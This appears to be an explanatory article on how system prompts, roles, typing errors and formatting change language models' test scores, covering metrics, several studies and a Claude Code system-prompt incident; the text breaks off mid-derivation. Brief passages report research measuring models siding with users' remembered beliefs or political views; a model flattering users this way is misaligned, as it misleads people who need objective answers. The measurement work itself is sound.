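# How system prompts and users' wording change the performance of frontier language models, and why stronger models can lose more

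## Prompts, system prompts and how sensitivity is measured

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers or test scores change when the wording or layout of its input changes but the task stays the same. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that have learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. One person may ask an assistant for a fact in a careful full sentence, while another asks for the same fact in five misspelled words. The company behind the assistant may also change its hidden instructions from one week to the next. Since 2023, researchers have measured the effects of such differences. Some found that punctuation alone changed scores by tens of percentage points, and some later experiments found that strong models lost more than weak ones. These results matter for comparing models by their test scores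 and for judging whether a model serves different users equally well.

### What the model receives

A language model processes a chat as one continuous sequence of text. Hugging Face, the company behind a popular library for running open models, explains how in its guide *Chat templates*. Developers first pretrain a model on general text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, partly with example conversations formatted as lists of messages. Each message has a role (system, user or assistant) and content. Software joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds special markers to show where each message begins and whose it is. The model replies by continuing the sequence.

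In the guide's example, the system message tells the chatbot to talk like a pirate, and the user message asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software writes a system marker, the pirate instruction, a user marker, the question and an assistant marker, in that order. The model, Zephyr-7B, then answers in pirate dialect that humans cannot eat helicopters. It receives both messages in the same text, and only the markers and its training distinguish them. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct come from the same pretrained model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

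The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. The user prompt is what the user types, including its style, spelling and layout. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides the first of these further: system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application. In ordinary usage both are system prompts. Both outrank the user's instructions in a conflict, and users may not know that either exists. (These definitions are from the version of October 2025. OpenAI reorganized the document a year later, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains.)

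The same model can have different system prompts in an app and through an API, the interface outside developers use to call it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company starts every conversation in its Claude apps with a system prompt that it revises periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API. A researcher who tests Claude through the API is therefore not testing quite what an app user gets. The app's prompt can also change while a model is in use. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows these documents, pointed to the page for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lists one prompt from October 2025 and another from January 2026, so the same question asked in the app before and after the January change would have reached the model as part of a different input.

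### Why one score usually rests on one wording

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. Before the model sees a question, a program inserts it into an instruction template, a piece of text with gaps for the question's contents. People choose what the template contains and how it is laid out, and could choose differently. The documentation in lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates* describes one common testing program, which puts the label "Question:" in front, lists the options under the letters A to D, can add solved examples as if they were earlier turns of the conversation, and can insert a system prompt before everything else.

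Benchmarks normally use one instruction wording per task, so reported accuracy is accuracy with that original wording. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) examined the main benchmarks of the time and found a single instruction template per task in MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM. LMENTRY, a smaller benchmark, averaged over three. The published reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose their templates.

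There are decent reasons for the habit. A shared template lets anyone test a new model on the same text as the old ones, and each extra wording requires another full run of the test, which gets expensive. The habit also rested on a testable assumption. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) observed in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that researchers rarely reported or discussed their templates because they assumed the effect of these choices was insignificant compared with the differences between models or between questions.

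### The measures

To test it, a researcher makes meaning-preserving changes, which leave the task and its correct answer as they were, and scores the model again. Suppose there are $N$ questions and several wordings of each, with wording 0 the original. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under wording $k$, and 0 if it does not. Accuracy under wording $k$ is

$$a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ik}$$

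and $a_0$ is the reported accuracy. Two simple measures compare the original with one reworded version:

$$\text{absolute drop} = a_0 - a_k \qquad\qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{a_0 - a_k}{a_0}$$

Absolute and relative drops in accuracy can give different answers about which model is less robust. Suppose a change of wording lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 80% and model B's from 50% to 43%. A loses more in absolute terms, 10 percentage points against B's 7, but B loses more in relative terms, 14% of its right answers against A's 11%. The absolute drop is more useful for counting failures, since on a thousand questions A loses 100 right answers and B loses 70. The relative drop is more useful for judging how much of a model's ability survives the rewording. Comparing errors gives a third result, because A's double, from 10% to 20%, while B's grow by about a seventh. Neither kind of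 drop shows that A is still 37 points more accurate than B after the change. A claim that stronger models are less robust can therefore be true on one measure and false on another with the same data.

Both drops are net figures, and they can hide a good deal of movement. A flip is a single question that goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when its wording changes. The share of questions that flip is

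$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |c_{i0} - c_{ik}|$$

If rewording a prompt turns 12 answers wrong and 10 others right on a test of 100 questions, accuracy falls by 2 points although 22 answers changed. Changes can offset each other like this because wording that hurts one question often helps another. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, attributed 54% of per-example variability to the interaction between wording and question.

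With more than two wordings, researchers also report the extremes:

$$\text{spread} = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_k c_{ik}$$

Spread is the difference in score between the best and worst wordings over the whole test. Worst-case accuracy is stricter because it counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right under every wording. If two wordings each give 80% accuracy but the errors fall on different questions, the spread is zero and the worst-case accuracy is 60%.

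Spread and worst-case accuracy both depend on how many wordings the researcher tries, because adding wordings can only widen the spread and lower the worst score. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points of spread on about 17% of their tasks. A spread from ten wordings is therefore not comparable to one from three hundred. Extremes are also a poor guide to typical performance, so Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that model developers report the average over many wordings. They recommend the maximum for somebody building a product around one fixed template. The average and maximum can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, the small open models Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B each reached 74% with their best wording but averaged 17% and 15%, respectively.

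The noise floor is how much results vary when nothing relevant changes. Chat models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get different answers on two runs. If one prompt is sent eleven times, the best score will probably be higher than the worst. A careful study measures this variation before comparing prompts. However, consistent answers to one prompt don't prove that a model is robust to changes in wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of models that select genes from laboratory data, used two similar prompts to request a ranked list of twenty genes from the same set. Some models gave nearly the same list every time they received the same prompt, but the lists for the two prompts had few genes in common.

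### Early findings, 2023 and 2024

Sclar and colleagues tested changes to prompt formatting that should barely affect meaning. They wrote a small grammar that generates formats by varying separators, spaces, capital letters and numbering style, while leaving the words alone. They mainly tested LLaMA-2, a family of open models that Meta released in July 2023. On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats each, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points. Differences reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). In one of the paper's examples, accuracy was 4.3% when a colon followed the labels "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons.

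Differences like these can distort comparisons between models because the models did not all prefer the same formats. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was about a 14% chance that another format would reverse their order by at least 2 points.

Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of prompts rather than the punctuation. They collected about 5,000 paraphrased instructions, most written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and ran 20 models on 39 tasks, for about 6.5 million test instances. Human checkers rejected 10% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and about 16% for another, which shows that a reworded prompt may no longer set the same task. Model rankings changed even among the valid paraphrases. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's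 score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. They tested each wording on only 100 sampled questions, so chance must explain some of the ranking changes, but a statistical test found differences beyond chance on 21 of 25 tasks.

In a smaller experiment with four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instruction gave a higher score than the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases, so the reported accuracy usually overstated how well the models did when the instruction was reworded.

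Both studies varied the instruction for a whole task. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) pointed out that real users do not write that way, and reworded complete requests instead. GPT-4 drafted ten paraphrases of each request and people corrected them. Because such requests have no single right answer, GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with its own reply to produce a win rate, where 50% means parity. The researchers took the best and worst scores among the eleven versions of each request, then averaged each over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 54.9% on the best versions and 9.4% on the worst, a gap of 45.5 points.

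The worst wording differs from request to request, so that gap is not a difference in accuracy between two ways of writing. No single way of writing brings the model down to 9%, and a user would see that result only by happening to choose the worst wording every time. The worst wordings also differed from model to model, with almost no overlap across all seven, so there is no list of bad phrases to avoid.

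The same experiment lets us compare model sizes. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average across wordings) divided by the average win rate.

| Model | Average win rate | Best minus worst | Standard deviation | Deviation ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.5% | 38.1 points | 13.3 points | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 24.0% | 47.2 points | 16.3 points | 68% |
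| Llama-2-70B-chat | 29.2% | 45.5 points | 15.6 points | 53% |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 15.3% | 32.2 points | 11.8 points | 77% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0% | 53.7 points | 19.1 points | 61% |

Cao and colleagues concluded from the standard deviations that scaling up a model improves its performance but does not make it more robust. This holds when variation is measured in points, since it grew slightly from the 7B to the 70B Llama model and a lot from the smaller to the larger Gemma model. As a share of average performance, however, variation shrank in both families, so the two measures disagree in real data as they did for models A and B.

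### Would better models outgrow the problem?

These studies left open the possibility that larger and better models might lose their sensitivity to wording, since a model that understands language better should recognize that two wordings set the same task. Results from three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Gemma are only weak evidence against this, and the 2023 study contains a hint that it is true. With 320 formats per task, Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The comparison is rough because they had to score the two models by different methods and ran the LLaMA model in a compressed form.

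Later work has not settled whether larger models are less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh, reviewing the literature in July 2026, wrote that the instability does not vanish with scale, but relied largely on the 2023 and 2024 results. A month later, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reported that smaller models were more sensitive, and that almost all chat models were steadier than the pretrained models they came from. It also reported that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models of the same family. Recent small models can still show large effects. In a test with material in Twi, a Ghanaian language, *AfriSyCo* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B chose an answer the prompt had endorsed 70.8% of the time with the original prompt and 4.2% of the time with a paraphrase.

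None of this research covers the strongest models now in use, because companies replace their models faster than researchers can run and publish experiments. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the launch of Claude Fable 5.1 to September 1, 2026, and by November the documentation around OpenAI's *Changelog* pointed developers to GPT-6.2. Most published tests of prompt sensitivity, including those on the leading models of 2025, used models that these have already replaced.

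## Changes to the system prompt: a length limit in Claude Code and assigned roles

### A length limit in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one instruction in a system prompt made Claude Code, a commercial programming tool, worse for four days in April 2026. Claude Code runs a Claude model as an agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands through tool calls (requests to other software). The model can also write text between calls.

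Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at greater length than Opus 4.6. The extra text made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. To prepare Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic, among other measures, added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the change for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

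Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the limit on April 20.

These removal tests are better evidence than the complaints, which began more than a month before the limit existed. The company had also lowered the default reasoning effort and introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Both problems had ended by April 10, but users who noticed a change after April 16 had just received a new model as well as a new prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites one Reddit user's success with a workaround as support for the diagnosis. The same user reported that the length instructions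 were still in the prompt after the announced reversal. Both points rest on that user's account alone.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not name the evaluation, say whether the drop was absolute or relative, or report how much the score normally varies between runs. A company that runs many evaluations will also see some scores fall by chance, although a drop in two models at once makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also said the limit hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might have no effect in a different prompt.

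Opus 4.7, the newer model, did not lose more performance than the older one, which is slightly surprising because it wrote more text between tool calls. If a model works out part of a problem in that text, a word limit removes some of the working and should have affected Opus 4.7 more. The published figures don't show how much either model shortened its writing, so this mechanism remains a guess.

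The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model. The company will test changes that might reduce the quality of the model's work for longer and release them gradually. Outside researchers could easily have missed this fault because it never affected the API, through which they usually test Claude. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that the company had changed the prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one, and wanted it to at least tell users.

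### Telling a model to be careless

The length limit was a style instruction that affected quality unintentionally. Researchers have also tested instructions that address quality directly, usually by giving the model a role. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 prompts on ten multimodal models, which accept images or video as well as text. Eight were open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were proprietary.

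In one prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details, rushes and makes frequent mistakes, and in two others, to act as a renowned professor of computer vision or a seasoned politician. They put these instructions after the question, in the user prompt, so the experiment tests the effect of roles, not of system prompts. The table gives accuracy on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 1,730 questions about images in 30 academic subjects. The plain instruction was to answer with the letter of the right option.

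| Model | Plain instruction | Professor | Politician | Careless student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3% | 55.5% | 54.6% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 60.6% | 58.0% | 39.6% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3% | 58.0% | 58.4% | 54.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 49.5% | 48.4% | 48.3% | 46.9% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 36.6% | 26.6% | 19.4% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 45.8% | 44.4% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.1% | 43.1% | 42.8% | 43.1% |
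| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% | 37.3% |

In the careless role, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 40 percentage points, or 69% of its right answers. GPT-4o lost 14 points, and most of the open models lost fewer than 5. The pattern was similar on the other two benchmarks, where Gemini fell from just over 50% to about 20%.

The professor role is a better baseline than the plain instruction, because all three role prompts ended with the same directions about how to give the answer and the plain instruction did not. Compared with the professor role, the careless student role lowers Gemini's score by 37 points and GPT-4o's by 21. InternVL2.5-1B scores 8 points lower as a careless student than with the plain instruction, but slightly higher than as a professor. Its drop came from the answer directions, which contained the placeholder "$LETTER". Under the politician role, the model copied the placeholder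 instead of choosing an option.

The proprietary models lost more than the open ones. InternVL2.5-38B, an open model, had the highest score with the plain instruction and lost less than 5 points, so the strongest model did not lose the most, at least if strength means reported accuracy.

Ismithdeen and colleagues argue that proprietary models respond more to whatever the prompt contains, helpful or not, because they have had more and better post-training in following instructions. If that is right, a model that follows instructions more closely should gain more from good instructions and lose more from bad ones, while changes that preserve an instruction's meaning should have little effect.

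Some of their other results are consistent with this. When they misspelled the instruction, GPT-4o's score on MMMU-Pro changed by 0.2 points and Gemini's by 1.1. When they changed how the model should present its answer, GPT-4o's score ranged from 52.7% to 66.2%. Telling the model to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score from 53.5% to 66.5% and Gemini's from 58.3% to 65.9%, but hardly helped the open models.

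The step-by-step comparison is flawed, however, because the two groups received different versions of the prompt. The proprietary models' version asked for the answer on the last line, which left room to reason first. The open models' version told them to think step by step and then respond only with a letter. Another prompt in the set gives a fairer comparison, because it asked every model for the answer on the last line and did not mention reasoning. With it, GPT-4o reached 66.2% and Gemini 65.8%, about the same as with the step-by-step prompt, while all six open models in the table fell by 1 to 4 points. So the difference between the two groups looks real, but the proprietary models probably benefited from the room to write rather than the advice to think.

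### Is a lower score a failure?

The careless-student prompt is a request for mistakes, so it changes the meaning of the task. A user who wanted to see how a careless student might answer would have no reason to complain about a low score. On this view, Gemini followed the prompt and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose score did not change, ignored it.

Ismithdeen and colleagues similarly write that an ideal model should struggle with misleading prompts, so scores that vary a lot may only reflect expected behavior. To allow for this, they sorted the prompts into encouraging, neutral and misleading groups and compared the models within each group. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini varied more than those of most of the open models in all three groups. The neutral prompts, which include the different ways of asking for the answer, do not request mistakes, so following such a request cannot explain the variation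 among them.

Gemini's 18.3% is also odd as an imitation of carelessness, because a student who rushes should do better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On the ten-option version of the test, Gemini scored 8.8%, again below chance (10%). The model may have recognized right answers and avoided them. It may also have written replies from which the researchers could extract no letter, which they counted as wrong. The published accuracies do not separate avoided answers from unreadable ones. If Gemini often gave no readable answer, part of its drop is a failure under any interpretation.

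A name makes a cleaner test, because it gives the model nothing to follow. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, told nine open models things like "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green" before setting them questions in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 2 and 72 billion parameters. There were 27 tasks, twelve names and six colors. For each task $T$, the researchers took the role that did worst compared with no role at all:

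$$\text{robustness}(T) = \min_{p}\,\bigl[a(p,T) - a(\varnothing,T)\bigr]$$

Here $a(p,T)$ is accuracy with the irrelevant role $p$ and $a(\varnothing,T)$ is accuracy without a role. The value should be zero, but it differed significantly from zero on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and on whether the role was a name or a color. In a few cases the value was positive, meaning the model did better with every irrelevant role than with none. The largest drops approached 30 points.

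This measure takes the worst case, so it overstates the typical effect. But a separate analysis of the average effect of irrelevant roles, across all models and tasks, still found a significant loss. Nobody asked these models to do worse, so the loss counts as a failure.

A regression that allowed for differences between families and tasks found no significant effect of model size on robustness, though with nine models it could have missed a modest one. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest figure, 14%, but Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B tied for the highest, so larger models were not consistently easier to disturb.

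Model size mattered more when the role implied a level of ability. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned the models education levels from "uneducated" to graduate school. Accuracy rose with education level on between 51% and 88% of tasks in the largest Llama and Gemma models, but there was usually no significant relation in the smaller versions or in Qwen models of any size. Qwen's lack of a pattern may be why the regression found no overall effect of size here either.

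*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a similar pattern in political opinions. It gave Gemma and Qwen models roles with different ideologies and had them answer the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. The larger models took clearly different positions for different roles, while the smallest stayed near the center whatever the role. The smallest models may just be bad at playing a part, but a researcher who measured only how far their answers moved would call them robust.

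The ability to follow instructions can also reduce unwanted effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of its answer, having it answer without a role and then revise in the role, and doing both. Across all nine models, the remedies did not improve robustness and made expert roles less useful. In the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, they brought the effect of names and colors closer to zero. But even in these two models, the revision method made accuracy follow the role's education level less closely, probably because the model stayed near its first answer.

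These results support a limited version of the instruction-following explanation. It explains well why performance drops sharply after prompts that ask for poor work, and why the performance of some large models changes more when a role implies low ability. It does not explain the effect of names and colors, which appears in both small and large models. The Claude Code incident does not support it either, because the newer and presumably more capable model lost no more than its predecessor.

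### Repeatability, opinions and roles

Some studies of roles use "robustness" for a quantity unrelated to correct answers. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models each play 100 characters. In each role, the model answered the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test that asks people to rate moral considerations and statements from 0 to 5. The researchers asked each question ten times per role, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

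Let $\sigma_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of the ten ratings for role $p$ and question $q$, and $\bar\sigma$ its average over all roles and questions. Let $\tau_q$ be the standard deviation, across roles, of the average ratings for question $q$. The two measures are

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q=1}^{30}\tau_q$$

$R$ measures repeatability and is high if the model gives the same rating each time it plays the same character. $S$ measures how much the ratings differ between characters.

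Repeatability ($R$) ranged from 3.27 for DeepSeek V3 to 107.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 33-fold difference. Because $R$ is an inverse measure of spread, the ratio makes the gap look larger than it would to someone reading the answers. The two scores correspond to average standard deviations of about 0.31 rating points for DeepSeek and 0.01 for Claude, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratio also depends on the randomness setting, which the researchers kept very low. In the OpenAI models they tested at several settings, the gaps in $R$ narrowed as randomness increased.

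A model's family, meaning the company that made it, accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of its repeatability, $R$, and size had no systematic effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92.0, close to the larger Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 27.7, higher than the full Gemini 2.5 Flash at 10.0. Costa and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training determines repeatability. That is plausible, but companies also differ in their pretraining data and in the software that runs their models.

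$S$ varied much less than $R$, from 0.66 for GPT-4o mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two were unrelated. Larger models in a series tended to change their answers slightly more between characters, but the trend was not statistically significant. On this test, the models differed much more in how consistently they played a character than in how far the character changed their answers.

Neither number measures how a role would affect accuracy, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer ten times. A high $S$ is not a fault either, because the prompt called for different people. The experiment does provide a noise floor, which differs between companies. An apparent effect of a role therefore needs more repeated runs to confirm in DeepSeek V3 than the same effect does in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

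*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) compared the political opinions several models expressed under system prompts with different political framings. The framing accounted for 88% of the variance in answers on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% on either. The interaction between framing and model accounted for another 8% and 5%, so the models differed more in how they responded to a particular framing than in their average positions.

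Those percentages depend on the prompts. Some of the framings were extreme, and neutral answers almost disappeared under them. Prompts that push answers to opposite ends of a scale will almost inevitably account for most of the variance, and milder ones would account for less. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varied the system prompt's role along with the identity and opinions of a simulated user. The role accounted for 25% of the variance in DeepSeek-V3.1 and about 21% in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, with most of the rest due to differences between the individual questions. The assigned role shifted the model's position but hardly changed how far the user's own statements could then move the model, accounting for at most 1.3% of the variance in that movement.

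### Changes that made little difference

When system prompts differ only in phrasing, the effects can be small. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models saw half of a person's answers to a survey and had to predict the rest. Several versions of the system prompt asked for consistency, one by referring to what the earlier answers implied and another by referring to a coherent personality and set of values. The differences between these versions were small on data from 100 participants. Another version told the model to contradict the earlier answers, and agreement with the person's real answers fell below chance. So the small differences between the other versions were not due to the models ignoring the system prompt.

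In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar null result with more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They studied assistants that remember facts about a user between conversations, which many products do by listing those facts in the system prompt. A model failed if it let an irrelevant memory affect its answer, or if it sided with the user's remembered beliefs when the question called for an objective reply. They gave each of 18 models three attempts at every question and counted one bad attempt as a failure. The median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant memories and 97% for siding with the user.

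Both kinds of failure stayed consistent across the different system prompts the researchers used. This is weak evidence about siding with the user, since a rate of 97% could hardly rise. The result for irrelevant memories is more informative because the models' rates ranged from 4% to 91% and could have moved either way. Both rates measure only misused memory, so a prompt that left them unchanged could still affect accuracy.

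Instructions about the memories themselves did have an effect. When Pulipaka and colleagues told five of the models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary, both kinds of failure became less common, but the models also made less use of memories that would have helped. An instruction to personalize every response had the opposite effect. The best compromise came from an automatic search over prompts, which produced instructions to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as fact.

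## Typing errors and spacing: the Brittlebench tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Developers write system prompts with some care, but users type quickly and make mistakes, some far more than others. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how typing errors, stray spaces and other meaning-preserving changes affect the scores of eight models. Two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were among the leading commercial models of 2025. The other six were open models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen3 (4, 8 and 32 billion). The researchers, from Meta and the Swiss university EPFL, published the test in March 2026 and revised its figures in October.

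### How the test changes a question

The questions come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (school and university subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA (mathematical word problems), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

A program changes the prompts in 14 ways, which fall into four groups. Word-level changes insert typing errors, delete very common words such as "the", put spaces around punctuation, add extra spaces between words, merge words or split them. Padding adds quotation marks, spaces or new lines to the prompt. Augmentation gives the model a role or adds an emotional appeal. Paraphrasing replaces words, rearranges the syntax or rewords the question freely.

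Romanou and colleagues did not add typing errors to equations, so that the correct answers would stay the same. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and three AI experts rated them on a five-point scale. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. For the other changes, the researchers turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and compared the original with the altered version. The average similarity was 0.962, where 1 is a perfect match. This is a weak check, because adding "not" to a question can reverse its answer and still leave the two embeddings similar.

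In a side experiment with HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. Some of that drop may come from tasks that the changes had spoiled, because the prompts contain code, and a program with a misspelled function name can fail the automatic test even if its logic is right.

The typing errors are also heavy, affecting half of all words. *PromptSet* (2024), a study of prompts that programmers had written into their software, estimated that only about one prompt in eight contained a typo. People chatting with an assistant are probably less careful than programmers, but few misspell half their words. When Romanou and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B with different numbers of errors, accuracy fell fairly steadily as errors increased, so ordinary typing should reduce accuracy less than the main results suggest.

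### What the two commercial models lost

In the October revision, the average drop was 2.58 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.13 for GPT-5 and 11.45 for Llama 3.1 8B. These averages use only the most harmful change in each of the four groups, so they are larger than the drop from a typical change. Over all 14 changes, Claude lost about 1.5 points on average and GPT-5 about 4.0. The table gives the drop for each change, averaged over the six benchmarks. A negative number means accuracy rose.

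| Group | Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typing errors | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| | Common words deleted | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| | Runs of spaces between words | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| | Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 |
| | Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 |
| | Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| Padding | Quotation marks | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| | Spaces | −1.46 | −0.83 |
| | New lines | −1.00 | 0.11 |
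| Augmentation | Role | 0.96 | 4.01 |
| | Emotional appeal | 0.59 | 4.07 |
| Paraphrasing | Words replaced | 0.08 | 4.83 |
| | Syntax rearranged | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| | Free rewording | −0.07 | 4.55 |

Brittlebench states that GPT-5 shows the largest absolute declines, which is true for paraphrasing but not for the average drop. Under paraphrasing, GPT-5 lost up to 5.66 points, while no open model in the main table lost more than about 1.2. But the average drop for Llama 3.1 8B was more than twice that of GPT-5. Llama's drop was also larger in relative terms, at least 11%, compared with about 7% for GPT-5 and 3% for Claude.

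The researchers also tested GPT-5 below its full capability, with its reasoning effort set to "minimal". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, this option returns answers faster, without extensive reasoning first. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), GPT-5 scored 68 at high effort on an index of eight benchmarks but only 44 at minimal effort, close to the score of the older GPT-4.1.

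GPT-5's losses under paraphrase are therefore poor evidence that the strongest models lose the most. Claude answered 78.64% of the original questions correctly, compared with 73.97% for GPT-5, and paraphrasing barely affected its performance. GPT-5 had fewer right answers to lose, so that can't explain why it lost more.

Nine of the 11 changes other than padding lowered GPT-5's score by similar amounts, between 3.5 and 5.7 points, although they ranged from a space before a comma to a complete rewording. This is odd because milder changes might be expected to do less harm, as they did with Claude. Something common to those runs, such as how the program extracted the answers, could have contributed, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. The confidence intervals around the averages are also wide.

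Runs of spaces between words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.49 points, its largest drop. Misspelling half the words lowered it less, and padding the prompt with spaces raised it slightly.

Tests on other open models do not show a consistent effect of size or ability on how much typing errors lower a model's score. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear correlation with size. On a benchmark of reasoning about stories, Phi-4 had the largest drop, 9.79%, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean text, at 71.8%, but lost almost nine times as many points to typing errors as Qwen2.5-7B. That ratio comes from 500 requests and one random set of errors, so it could easily change in another run.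 Writing everything in lower case made no measurable difference. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), which used competition mathematics problems in several languages, did find that larger models were more robust, but even Qwen3-8B, one of the larger models it tested, did noticeably worse when errors were frequent.

### Changes in ranking

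According to the abstract of *Brittlebench*, a single change alters the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models. Claude stayed ahead of GPT-5 under all 14 changes, but the size of its lead varied. It was 4.7 points on the original questions, 2.7 with runs of spaces and 10 with rearranged syntax.

Many of the ranking changes among the open models were small. Romanou and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With six models, swapping two neighbors lowers it to 0.94. When prompts contained no solved examples, spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, equivalent to one or two such swaps. New lines changed the rankings more, giving an average of 0.63. Rankings changed less when prompts included solved examples.

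Pairs of changes hurt performance more than single changes did. In a test of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, and the same two changes could have quite different effects depending on their order.

### The brittleness score

Romanou and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. Their method starts with one question. Let $q_i$ be the share of wordings under which the model answers question $i$ correctly. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, so the variance of the answers to that question is $q_i(1-q_i)$. This is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model is right under half the wordings. Averaging over all $N$ questions gives the variance due to wording:

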